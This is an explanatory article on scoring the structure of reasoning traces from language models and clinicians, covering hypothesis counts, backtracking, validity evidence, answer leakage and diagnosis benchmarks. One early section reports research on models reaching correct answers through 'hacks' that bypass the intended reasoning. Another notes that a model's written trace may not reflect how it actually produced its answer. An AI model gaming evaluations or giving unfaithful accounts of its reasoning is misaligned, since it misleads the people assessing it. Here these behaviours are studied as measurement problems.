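# Scoring the structure of reasoning without checking the answer

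## What a structural metric measures and how it can be tested

A structural metric scores the form of a piece of reasoning without checking whether its final answer is correct. It may count the explanations someone considers, the times they go back on an earlier step, the plans they make for results they do not yet have, or the words they use to express doubt. The score is computed from a reasoning trace, which is the written steps that a person or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) produces before or alongside an answer. Medical students write such traces as case notes and school pupils write them as essays, so researchers and teachers in medicine and education have used scores of this kind for decades. AI researchers took them up more recently, when models began to write out long chains of reasoning. In each setting, the score is useful only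 if the form of reasoning correlates with its quality, which has to be tested.

### Answers, steps and form

The usual way to grade reasoning is to compare the final answer with a key. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but many tasks have no key. Nobody can yet mark a forecast about next year, and some patients leave hospital without a confirmed diagnosis. Even where a key exists, a right answer can come from bad reasoning.

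*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach correct answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry by avoiding the intended reasoning. It classed a correct solution as a hack when the model had replaced the step the problem was meant to test with a guess or a search. Of the eleven models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest share of hacks among its credited answers (8.2%). GPT-4.1, which the researchers included as a deliberately weak comparison, had the largest (44.1%). In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It worked out that the primes must lie near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. This was classed as a hack because the model showed no number theory, though a mathematician might accept the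 solution, since a number has only one prime factorization. The percentages therefore depend on experts' judgment of what each problem is meant to test.

A second way to grade is to check each step for truth. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria that researchers use into four groups: groundedness (the step agrees with the facts given), validity (it contains no error of inference), coherence (earlier steps supply what it relies on) and utility (it helps to reach the correct answer). Checking steps can expose faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which an answer key cannot detect. The paper cites a benchmark, ProcessBench, in which up to 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems had invalid traces. But the checker has to know the subject well enough to judge every step. Ren and colleagues point out that step checks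 can also pass a hack, because a model that guesses candidates may test each one against the stated conditions without a mistake.

Structural scoring needs no answer key and, at least in principle, no expert in the subject, but it counts a false step as much as a true one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has been found so far. A fixed recipe of five steps would not qualify, however long the steps. If reasoning is a search, its turns and dead ends might leave a visible shape in the trace that a structural metric could measure. That inference goes further than the paper, which argues that evaluators should judge whether traces are valid and whether they are faithful to the process that produced the answer.

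Some existing benchmarks combine structural metrics with metrics that require an answer key. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to explanation, reports the number of steps in the chain, the number of uncertainty markers (words or phrases that express doubt) and the step at which a model first considers its eventual answer, all of which are structural. It also reports the share of steps in which the correct answer is under consideration and a helpfulness score that gives a step +1 for moving toward the reference answer. These two are not structural because they require the key. Its count of "useful" steps, which explicitly prove or disprove some hypothesis, is harder to classify. It doesn't require the key, but deciding whether a step really proves something requires judging content.

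### Three things called branching

Researchers use the word "branching" for at least three things. The first is considering rival hypotheses, as when a doctor writes that a patient's chest pain could come from a heart attack or a clot in the lung. Doctors call the list of these hypotheses the differential diagnosis, and the number of hypotheses is the trace's hypothesis breadth. The second is backtracking, or abandoning a line of search, as when the doctor pursues acid reflux for a few lines and drops it because it does not fit. The third is making an if-then plan, such as treating a heart attack if a blood test is positive and ordering a scan if it is negative.

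Each of these relates to skill differently. Considering rival hypotheses helps a writer avoid overlooking a cause. Many abandoned attempts may mean that the writer catches errors, or that the writer makes a lot of them. An if-then plan may involve no error or hesitation at all. A proof by cases in mathematics has the same structure, because the author must reach a conclusion under every possibility. A score that adds the three together can rise for largely unrelated reasons, so two papers that both report "more branching" may not have measured the same thing.

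### Extracting structure from text

The cheapest method is to count words from a fixed list. *PHRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how language models cope with false statements planted in a question, has a measure of this type called branching complexity. Its list has seven entries: "or", "either", "may", "possibly", "but", "on the other hand" and "case". The formula is

branching complexity = 100 × (number of matches) ÷ (number of words),

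so a response with three matches in 150 words scores 2. Anyone can recompute it. But "or" joins rival hypotheses and also appears in "two or three days", and "case" turns up in proofs by cases and in the filler phrase "in this case". The benchmark's own results give some reason for doubt as well. In the four models that received a closer look, branching complexity was highest on average where the model sidestepped the planted falsehood, and not where it identified and corrected it.

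A longer list does not remove the difficulty. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the products of chemical reactions and counted backtracking phrases in their traces. The list includes reversals ("wait", "hmm", "actually"), revisions ("instead", "rather than", "let me reconsider") and rival options ("alternatively", "another possibility"), so the total combines at least two of the three senses of branching. A chemist who writes that a reaction gives substitution rather than elimination would add to the count without changing her mind. Aneesh and colleagues froze the list before running any interventions, which rules out tuning it to the results. They say they had not validated it against human labels, and they use it only to compare conditions.

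Their results support that caution. Before any training, the model averaged 11.9 matches per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 6.2 without the word "wait". It backtracked in every trace and predicted 1.2% of products correctly. After training on a larger model's terse explanations, it backtracked in 13% of traces and predicted 31.0% correctly. This doesn't establish that backtracking hurt accuracy, because the training also taught the model chemistry. In a cleaner comparison, a prompt told the trained model to consider at least two products and check its earlier inferences. The count rose from 0.27 to 0.66 matches per 1,000 tokens, but accuracy did not improve.

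Researchers can use a model judge, a language model that labels or grades a trace, instead of a word list. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) split traces into chunks and had Llama 4 Maverick label each chunk as progress or review. Progress chunks added new information that later steps relied on, while review chunks checked, restated or undid earlier work. The judge also received the five chunks before and the five after, context that a word list doesn't use. Its labels matched the researchers' own 90% of the time, which is decent for one distinction in mathematical and scientific text, but model judges need to be tested again for each new label and subject.

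The most ambitious method converts the whole trace into a graph, with steps as nodes and the links between them as arrows. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write each trace in Graphviz, a plain-text language for drawing diagrams, and color each node by whether the attempt had succeeded or failed. Such a graph can be used to calculate quantities that a word list can't provide, such as the failed-step fraction, which is the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Every graph compiled without an error, which is evidence that the syntax was correct, but a graph with correct syntax can still misdescribe the trace.

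Judges and graphs both depend on where one step ends and the next begins. Splitting a trace at sentence breaks or blank lines is easy, but Lee and Hockenmaier note that a trace's layout reflects its model's training data, so the same rule produces coarse steps for one model and fine steps for another. This difference affects any score expressed as a share of steps.

### Two chest-pain traces scored by hand

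A small invented case shows how the scores work. A 61-year-old man has a sudden tearing pain in his chest that spreads to his back, and his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. One doctor writes:

> This could be a heart attack or possibly a pulmonary embolism. Pericarditis may also fit. Reflux is another candidate. Wait, he has no history of it and antacids did nothing, so I drop reflux. If the troponin is raised, I will treat a heart attack; if it is normal, I will scan for an embolism. I am not sure, but I settle on a heart attack.

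(A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the lung, pericarditis an inflammation around the heart, and troponin a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle dies.) A colleague writes:

> Sudden tearing pain that spreads to the back, with a large pressure difference between the arms, means an aortic dissection. I will order a CT angiogram now and call the surgeons.

| Score | First trace | Second trace |
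|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis breadth | 4 | 1 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 0 |
| If-then plans | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertainty markers | 4 | 0 |
| Branching complexity, as in *PHRBENCH* | 6.1 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | Wrong | Right |

The first trace names four conditions, drops one of them, and makes one plan that covers both results of the blood test. Its uncertainty markers are "could", "possibly", "may" and "not sure". Scorers could still disagree about these counts. One who counted the plan's two arms separately would record 2 plans instead of 1, and another might count "candidate" as an uncertainty marker. Branching complexity comes from four matches ("or", "possibly", "may" and "but") in 66 words.

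The word lists make errors that are easy to trace. The doctor in the first trace reverses herself only once, but the backtracking list of Aneesh and colleagues would give a count of two because it includes both "wait" and "another candidate". If the second doctor had begun with "In this case", his branching complexity would have risen from 0 to 2.9, even though he considered no second hypothesis.

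The wrong trace scores better on every structural measure. Its real fault is that it never mentions the tearing quality of the pain or the difference between the arms, and counting hypotheses or hedges does not detect that. One invented case cannot show whether the scores generally favor right or wrong traces. The first doctor's breadth might well work better over a hundred patients, even though it failed on this one. Her colleague stopped at the first diagnosis that matched, a habit that would serve him badly with a patient whose dissection looked like an ordinary heart attack.

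### Validity evidence

Deciding such questions requires validity evidence, which is evidence that a score measures the ability it is said to measure (what psychologists call the construct). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes two threats to validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick described. A test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something else. A count of "wait" has both problems, because it misses changes of mind expressed in other words and raises the scores of people who say "wait" out of habit.

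In this tradition, a score is validated for a particular use. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for people who assess doctors and nurses, compares a test of skill to a medical test. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because antigen levels are often raised in healthy men and lead to needless biopsies, but it remains useful for following patients after treatment. Similarly, a backtracking count might be good enough to compare two prompts but unfit to rank two students. The primer sets out five sources of validity evidence, which come from Messick's work.

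Evidence about content concerns whether the scored features represent the construct. Here one would ask why to count these seven words, or why to count hypotheses but not the findings that distinguish between them. The definition of reasoning as search gives a reason to count reversals, but no reason to count "or".

Evidence about response process concerns whether the record reflects what the person did. Cheating and badly trained raters can make a person's record inaccurate. Language models raise a more basic problem, because the written trace may not be what produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes two measures. One tests whether the answer depends on the trace once the question is fixed. The other tests whether the answer still depends on the question once the trace is fixed; if it does, the trace left something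 out. The study of chemical reasoning illustrates the problem. The larger model that wrote the training explanations could see the correct product and was instructed to be concise and follow fixed headings. Only 11% of its traces contain a backtracking phrase. That figure may reflect the instructions or the visible answer, and Aneesh and colleagues say they cannot separate the two.

Internal structure covers how the parts of a score relate to one another and to the construct, and it includes reliability, the consistency of the scores. For structural metrics the form that matters most is inter-rater reliability, the agreement between independent raters. Raw agreement flatters, because raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

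κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* uses a panel of language models that vote as its judge. Experts marked 103 solutions as hacks and 190 as clean. The panel caught 63 of the hacks and cleared 158 of the clean solutions, so it agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would produce about 55% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.45, which is moderate. A panel that cleared every solution would have agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Only one expert labeled each solution, so it is unknown how often two experts would have agreed. For numerical scores, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated.

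Reliability is necessary, but Cook and Hatala warn that no amount of it replaces the other kinds of evidence. For example, a program that counts the word "or" in a text gets the same count every time, but that doesn't show that the count measures the structure of the reasoning.

Researchers most often test a score's validity by checking how it relates to other measures. A sound score should rise with other measures of the same ability, and experts should score higher on it than novices. It should also not track things other than that ability, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists as discriminant evidence. In *A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education*, the two most common kinds of evidence were relations to other variables, examined in 63% of studies, and internal structure, examined in 47%. According to *Measurement Without Validity*, researchers who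 evaluate AI have paid limited attention to construct validity of any kind.

The last source is the consequences for people or models once the score matters. If students learn that longer lists of diagnoses earn marks, they can write longer lists. A metric that worked before anyone tried to score well on it may then stop working.

### Answer leakage

A structural score should ignore whether the answer is right, but this is hard to do in practice. Answer leakage occurs when the correct answer influences such a score, sometimes through the scoring instructions. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a model judge rate traces from 1 to 5 on coherence and three other qualities, and the prompt includes the correct answer along with the trace. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) labels a trace "strong" for overall quality only if its logic leads to the correct conclusion. Both designs are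 reasonable if the aim is a general grade. But if a researcher then reports that strong traces are more often right, that result is at least partly a consequence of the labeling rule.

A judge that knows whether the final answer is correct may let that affect its structural score, so Ren and colleagues gave their judge the problem and the solution but not the reference answer or the verdict on correctness. A capable judge may still solve the problem itself and mark down a trace that reaches a different answer. Reassuringly, Feng and colleagues report that a trace can end in a wrong answer with every step marked as successful, even when Claude is able to recognize that the answer is wrong, because "failed" in their scheme refers only to an attempt that the trace abandons. A direct test would be to change only the final answer of a trace and see whether its structural score changes. Knowing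 the outcome can also bias human raters. An examiner who knows that the patient had a dissection may read the first doctor's hedging as confusion, but might have called it prudence if she had been right.

### Length and difficulty

Longer traces have room for more hypotheses, reversals and hedges, so raw counts of these partly measure length. The standard correction is to divide by the number of words. *AbductionBench* reports its uncertainty markers both as a total and as the share of steps that contain one. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) corrects for length by averaging its trace measures over tokens before relating them to correctness.

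Dividing by length does not always remove its effect. In *PHRBENCH*, branching complexity is already a rate per 100 words. Yet across its 18 models, response length, branching complexity and a third measure, of how often the likely next word shifts sharply from one sentence to the next, correlate with one another at between 0.86 and 0.98. Correlations that high make it hard to tell whether branching adds any information beyond length. Higher scores also did not go with higher accuracy at the top of the table. With true background statements in the prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 43 tokens per answer, scored 0.58 on branching complexity and got 61.6% right, while Qwen3-235B averaged 365 tokens, scored 4.16 and got 58.2% right.

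Difficulty does more damage, because it can create a relationship out of nothing. People and models backtrack more on hard problems, and they also fail more on hard problems. Suppose a model writes 100 traces on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, with these results:

| Problems | Traces with backtracking | Right | Traces without backtracking | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
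| Hard | 90 | 27 (30%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 36 (36%) | 100 | 84 (84%) |

Within each difficulty level, backtracking makes no difference to accuracy. When the levels are pooled, traces with backtracking are correct 36% of the time and the others 84%. This 48-point gap arises entirely because nine in ten of the backtracking traces come from hard problems. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the model instead backtracked mainly on easy problems, the same arithmetic would make backtracking look very helpful.

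The remedy is to collect several traces for each problem and compare them only with one another. Feng and colleagues generated 16 traces per question. For each trace, they subtracted the question's average from the metric, did the same for correctness, and correlated the results. Questions that a model always or never got right dropped out, because their traces don't differ in correctness. Sorting problems into broad levels, as in the table, is a weaker version of this, because problems within a level still differ.

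The method suits language models, which can attempt a question 16 times without remembering earlier attempts. Because people remember cases they have already diagnosed, studies of medical students and other people tend to give one case to many participants. This holds the difficulty of the case constant but lets knowledge, training and fluency vary along with the structure of what participants write. A within-problem correlation can help to choose the best of one model's attempts, but it does not justify concluding that a model or a student who backtracks less is the better reasoner.

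## Counting the hypotheses considered

Researchers call several things branching, and considering rival hypotheses is the one most clearly linked to good reasoning. A doctor who never considers aortic dissection, for example, will not diagnose it. To count the hypotheses considered, a scorer has to decide when two hypotheses are the same, how much attention a hypothesis needs to count, and how to treat ones that the question supplied.

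### What counts as one hypothesis

GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses for a published hospital case shows how much depends on the first decision. The patient was infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) includes the list in a table. Six of its nine entries are cellulitis, a skin infection, each with a different cause. The others are gas gangrene, compartment syndrome and erysipelas, a shallower skin infection. A scorer who counts lines gets nine hypotheses, and one who merges the six kinds of cellulitis gets four. A doctor choosing an antibiotic would want the six kept separate because the bacterium matters, while a surgeon deciding whether to operate might be content to merge them.

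*AbductionBench* uses a model judge to count the hypotheses in each step of a trace that were not raised in earlier steps. The sum over all steps is the breadth, which the benchmark calls branchiness. When the model being tested has to propose its own explanations, the judge also gives a diversity score of 1 if they involve different mechanisms or causes, and 0 if they are rewordings of one idea or if there are fewer than two. The benchmark's team read samples of the judge's output and revised the prompts, but has no full statistics on agreement, so nobody knows how often a second judge would merge the same hypotheses.

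This count includes every hypothesis the trace mentions, even those it doesn't test. The first doctor in the invented chest-pain case therefore had a breadth of 4, although she checked only reflux against the facts she already had. If only tested hypotheses counted, her breadth would be 1, or 3 if the planned blood test for a heart attack or an embolism counted as testing.

*AbductionBench* has two further measures that partly make up for this. The mention ratio divides all references to hypotheses by the number of distinct hypotheses. The first doctor refers to her four by name eight times, a ratio of 2. Comparison exhaustiveness counts how often the trace weighs hypotheses directly against one another:

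comparison exhaustiveness = comparisons ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2),

where n is the number of hypotheses and the divisor is the number of possible pairs. Her plan for the blood test is one comparison, and four hypotheses make six pairs, so she scores 0.17. If she had added six more diagnoses without discussing them, her breadth would have risen to 10 and her exhaustiveness would have fallen to 1 in 45, or 0.02. That makes exhaustiveness harder to inflate with a longer list, though she could still raise it by writing "more likely than" a few more times.

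When a question lists four suspects, a trace that runs through them has a breadth of 4 even though the model proposed none of them. *AbductionBench* counts supplied options when a trace discusses them, and it uses their number as n in the formula above. Average breadth on two sets of multiple-choice questions may therefore differ only because one set offers more choices. Breadth on such questions is also weak evidence of the ability to generate hypotheses, because recognizing an explanation is much easier than thinking of one. On a set of short everyday stories, the models picked the better explanation 84.5% of the time on average, but when they had to write their own, a judge accepted 38.2%.

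### Breadth in right and wrong traces

*AbductionBench* found little evidence that more hypotheses mean better reasoning. Traces from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6 Luna had an average diversity score of 0.70 when the answer was wrong and 0.59 when it was right. A second analysis compared right and wrong traces from all eight language models within each dataset. The wrong traces contained more new hypotheses around the middle.

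Difficulty could explain much of this, because each dataset contains both easy and hard cases. The benchmark collected three traces per question, enough to compare traces within a problem, but its published analysis is only at the dataset level. Trace length also matters, since accuracy fell as traces grew beyond a few steps. GPT-5.6 Luna got 78.5% right on short questions with two-step traces and 53.1% with eight-step traces.

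Comparison exhaustiveness, by contrast, was higher in right traces (0.62) than in wrong ones (0.52). This fits the view that comparing hypotheses helps more than collecting them. But some of the gap may be due to how the score is calculated. When a model proposes its own explanations, each extra one increases the divisor, so a trace with more hypotheses scores lower for the same number of comparisons.

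A trace can consider every suspect in a murder mystery and still fail. In one mystery, a customer dies in the fitting room of a department store, and the question names four suspects. GPT-5.6 Luna brought up all four and called the actual murderer "a likely suspect", but it never weighed one suspect against another, and it then named a man it had hardly discussed. The trace's breadth was 4, the most the options allowed, and its comparison exhaustiveness was 0.

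Changing hypotheses over time did not reliably help either. In another task, models received evidence about a cyberattack in batches and named the likely attacker after each one. They kept the same name throughout 78.5% of the 400 episodes, which looks like too little breadth, but the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never identified the right attacker.

### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

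A plain count fails because it gives a sound hypothesis and a useless one the same weight. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, avoid this by using puzzles for which a program can list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. They ask a model for a number of proposals, usually as many as there are fitting hypotheses, and calculate three ratios:

- validity = proposals that fit the evidence ÷ all proposals
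- uniqueness = proposals that do not repeat an earlier one ÷ all proposals
- recovery = different proposals that fit the evidence ÷ all hypotheses that fit

One of their puzzles shows a structure of blocks from above and asks what it might look like in three dimensions. Suppose that only one square of the grid is occupied, that a stack can be up to ten blocks high and that no block can float. Ten structures fit the view, one for each height. Four models that each make ten proposals could score as follows:

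| Proposals | Different proposals | Validity | Uniqueness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten heights | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One height and nine different impossible structures | 10 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| The same height ten times | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Five heights, three repeats and two different impossible structures | 7 | 80% | 70% | 50% |

The first two models tie at 10 on hypothesis breadth (the second column), although one found every solution and the other found only one. Their validity scores differ, but the model that repeats itself still gets full marks for validity. Recovery scores are lower when a model gives invalid hypotheses and when it repeats itself.

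In one puzzle about cause and effect, a model is given data on which parts of a network respond when another part is disturbed, and must propose diagrams of the connections. With six parts, 72.8% of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, compared with 59.3% of Claude Opus 4's. But GPT-4o recovered just 6.7% of the possible diagrams, while Claude Opus 4 recovered 51.1%, because most of GPT-4o's proposals were repeats. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each recovered more than 99%, so this puzzle no longer distinguishes between the better models of 2025.

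Chen and colleagues also had to decide when two hypotheses count as distinct. Because their puzzles are formal, they could write this as a rule, whereas no comparable rule exists for diagnoses. The rule treats two diagrams as the same if they have the same arrows between the same labeled points. It also treats the formulas "x and y" and "y and x" as the same, but it does not merge every pair of logically equivalent formulas.

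Of validity, uniqueness and recovery, only uniqueness is a structural metric. Validity requires a program that checks each proposal against the evidence, and recovery requires a complete list of the hypotheses that fit, which is an answer key with many entries. Neither is available for a patient with an unexplained fever. A scorer without a key can use only uniqueness and the plain count, and in the table above both give a perfect result to the model with nine useless proposals.

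### Experts and novices

Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka found in work published in 1978 that excellent and average physicians did not differ in how many hypotheses they generated in total, how many they kept in mind at once, or how soon they formed the first. Medical researchers had good reason to expect that better doctors would consider more hypotheses. Medical students also formed hypotheses early.

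In a later review, Norman (2005) wrote that experts had better hypotheses, not more or quicker ones. The accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. *Contextual factors in the activation of first diagnostic hypotheses* (1987) similarly reported that experts produced almost 50% more correct hypotheses than novices. According to *LCS*, a chapter on the role of medical knowledge in diagnosis, psychologists had already found that expert chess players did not consider more moves or search more deeply than weaker players. Findings like these shifted researchers' attention from the process of reasoning to the knowledge behind it.

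In an earlier experiment, *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, Sprafka (1973) gave three diagnostic problems to 30 students about to enter their fourth year of medical school. She told some to form hypotheses early, told others to withhold judgment until the end, and gave the rest neither instruction. Some students also had to think aloud. She then regrouped them by whether they had generated at least ten hypotheses and whether they had started early or late. The combination of number and timing affected how thoroughly they gathered information on only one of the problems. Thirty students are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

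Sprafka also found that, on one problem, the instructions and the requirement to think aloud jointly affected how many hypotheses the students generated. This complicates any breadth score, because asking people to record their reasoning can change how many hypotheses they generate.

Considering more hypotheses is weakly associated with success. In another experiment, six internists, six residents and six senior medical students worked up the same seven cases with an actor playing the patient. After correction for experience, each additional hypothesis they evaluated was associated with about 8% higher odds of a correct diagnosis. At that rate, five more hypotheses would correspond to a rise from a 50% chance of being right to about 60%. Exploring the correct diagnosis early was associated with odds about 24 times as high, but a scorer can't measure that without knowing the answer, and a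 person who has already thought of the correct diagnosis is close to solving the case.

The human evidence therefore suggests a weak positive relationship at best. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka also found that success on one problem did little to predict success on another, which is a reason not to rank people by how many hypotheses they consider on a single case.

### Scoring a differential against a key

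Researchers can also score a differential diagnosis on whether it contains the right conditions. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, did this for 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, using 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case leads from the differential through tests to a final diagnosis and its management. Models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where the share of questions without a fully correct answer often exceeded 80%. In a regression over all the models, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses.

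This score depends on an answer key, so it is not a structural measure of breadth. In the manual's questions, the reader selects every option that applies, and medical students matched each model's free-text answer to the options and the key. An answer earned full credit only if it included every correct option and excluded every wrong one. If the key for the chest-pain patient were dissection, heart attack and embolism, a model that named all three would lose full credit by adding pericarditis. A longer list can therefore lower the score, whereas it raises a plain count.

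The failure rate rises just as much when a model lists too many conditions as when it lists too few, so it cannot establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models settle too early on a single answer while clinicians preserve uncertainty. It is also a strict standard for questions with several correct options. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all eight right only 17% of the time. A final diagnosis usually leaves fewer chances for error. The study also had no human comparison group, so it does not show that doctors would have done better under the same rule.

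Rao and colleagues left reasoning settings off in models that had them, so they describe their results as a baseline. They combine accuracy on the five kinds of question into a score called PrIME-LLM, the area of a five-cornered chart divided by the largest possible area. They recommend it partly because it separates models more widely than average accuracy does. Much of that separation comes from the formula, because a model with the same accuracy on all five kinds of question scores the square of that accuracy. Average accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. The squares of those figures are 0.66 and 0.81, close to the 0.64 and 0.78 that Rao and colleagues give as examples of weak and strong PrIME-LLM scores.

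### When a longer list earns more points

An answer key does not prevent padding if the rubric rewards correct entries and ignores wrong ones. This problem is central to a dispute about *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science* that compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians. Its most quoted result comes from five cases about how to manage a patient, where the median score was 89% for o1-preview, an early version of o1 from 2024, and 34% for physicians using conventional resources such as internet searches.

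allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blog post that reprints a letter to the journal, argues that the rubric measured listing. One question, on how to investigate unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A physician who named six one-point items would get 32% on that question, even if those six were all the patient needed. The letter concedes that a question on antibiotics does give zero points for clinically wrong choices.

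The letter finds the same problem in the scoring of diagnoses. On 101 difficult published cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was right in 66.3% (top-1 accuracy), and its first ten included the right one in 81.2% (top-10 accuracy). The gap is wider in the main text of the *Science* paper, which reports that for its full set of 143 cases, the first diagnosis was right in 52% and the list included the right one in 78.3%. The graders used a scale from 0 to 5 and gave full marks to any list that included the exact diagnosis, regardless of its position. o1-preview scored 5 for the patient with *Erysipelothrix*, although it named anthrax as the most likely cause and put the correct infection third.

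A long list still has to contain the right entry to score well. GPT-4's list for that patient had nine entries to o1-preview's seven, and it scored 3. The same applies to the plans for further tests, which graders marked from 0 to 2. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed about 30 tests and four specialist consultations, and got 1 point. One objection in the letter is that the plan lost no points for an unnecessary bone marrow biopsy, though it proposed the biopsy only if other findings suggested leukemia. For another patient, a plan with 20 entries left out the blood ammonia test that the diagnosis depended on, and got 0.

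The top-1 and top-10 figures show that longer lists raise a score, but they don't show that list length is why the model beat the physicians. Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview also outperformed the physicians on top-1 accuracy, where extra entries cannot help.

The objection is harder to dismiss for the management cases. Neither the paper nor the letter compares scores at equal length, so the share of the 55-point gap that comes from listing is unknown. GPT-4 can also produce long lists easily, yet it scored 42% on the same cases, close to the physicians, which suggests that listing doesn't explain the whole gap. Another objection in the letter is that the physicians' scores came from an earlier study with different graders. The letter's summary also describes the physicians as having worked on different cases, which is incorrect for the management comparison.

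Two other experiments limited how much anyone could list. In one, participants gave three diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and three next steps. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. In the statistical model, the difference was about 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 41. The letter describes this advantage as small or absent, but with only six cases, the result is compatible with either no advantage or a very large one.

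The other experiment used the records of 76 real emergency patients. Brodeur and colleagues cut every list to five diagnoses, and two physicians graded the lists without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. These are the shares of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
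| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is better evidence of an advantage than the management cases, because a model could not do better just by naming twenty conditions. The letter interprets the shrinking gap as a sign that listing helps most when there is little information to narrow the possibilities. The gap may also shrink because every good diagnostician scores close to the maximum once the test results are in. Even with a limit of five, the lists could differ in length, so a physician who wrote two diagnoses had fewer chances to be right than a model that wrote five.

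Despite the 89% figure, Brodeur and colleagues caution that benchmarks built from tidied-up cases and teaching questions may overstate how well models would perform on messier clinical data. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions often concern who needs care first and where a patient should go. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, similarly said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the emergency task was to give a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that o1-preview did not clearly improve on earlier models at naming the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. None of the limitations they list concerns the length of answers.

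A fairer management score could limit everyone to the same number of actions or deduct points for harmful and wasteful ones. Experts would have to decide which actions lose points. A limit needs no answer key, so it also works for a purely structural count of hypotheses, but it removes much of the variation the count was meant to measure. If everyone is allowed five hypotheses and names all five, they all have a breadth of 5.

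## The graph of steps: branches, dead ends and backtracking

A count of hypotheses doesn't show what happened to them. Two doctors who each name four conditions have the same breadth, even if one rules out three in turn and the other moves between all four without settling. A graph of the steps records this difference, because its arrows show which earlier steps each step used and its labels show which attempts the writer gave up. Most of the evidence on such graphs comes from language models working on mathematics, science and code, where researchers can use an answer key to check whether the shape of a trace is associated with a correct answer.

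### From a trace to a graph

To build the graph, researchers split the trace into steps, label what each step does, draw an arrow to each step from the earlier ones it relies on, and mark abandoned attempts. Feng and colleagues gave Claude a single prompt for all of this. The prompt required one node for each distinct step, from the problem statement to the final answer, including every failed attempt. A new attempt had to branch from the point where it left the earlier reasoning, not from the dead end before it.

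The following invented trace works out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5:

| Step | Content | Relies on | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem statement | – | No |
| 2 | List them: 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 17, 19, 21 … this will take too long | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | Count the numbers divisible by 2 or 5 and subtract | 1 | No |
| 5 | 50 are divisible by 2 | 4 | No |
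| 6 | 20 are divisible by 5 | 4 | No |
| 7 | 50 + 20 = 70, which leaves 30 | 5, 6 | Yes |
| 8 | Wait, that counts the multiples of 10 twice | 5, 6 | No |
| 9 | There are 10 multiples of 10 | 8 | No |
| 10 | 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 | 5, 6, 9 | No |
| 11 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 10 | No |
| 12 | Final answer: 40 | 11 | No |

The failed-step fraction follows directly:

failed-step fraction = failed nodes ÷ all nodes = 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25.

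Small decisions change this score. Someone who treated steps 2 and 3 as one step would get 2 out of 11, or 0.18. Someone who saw step 8 as the end of the failed attempt rather than the start of the repair would get 4 out of 12, or 0.33.

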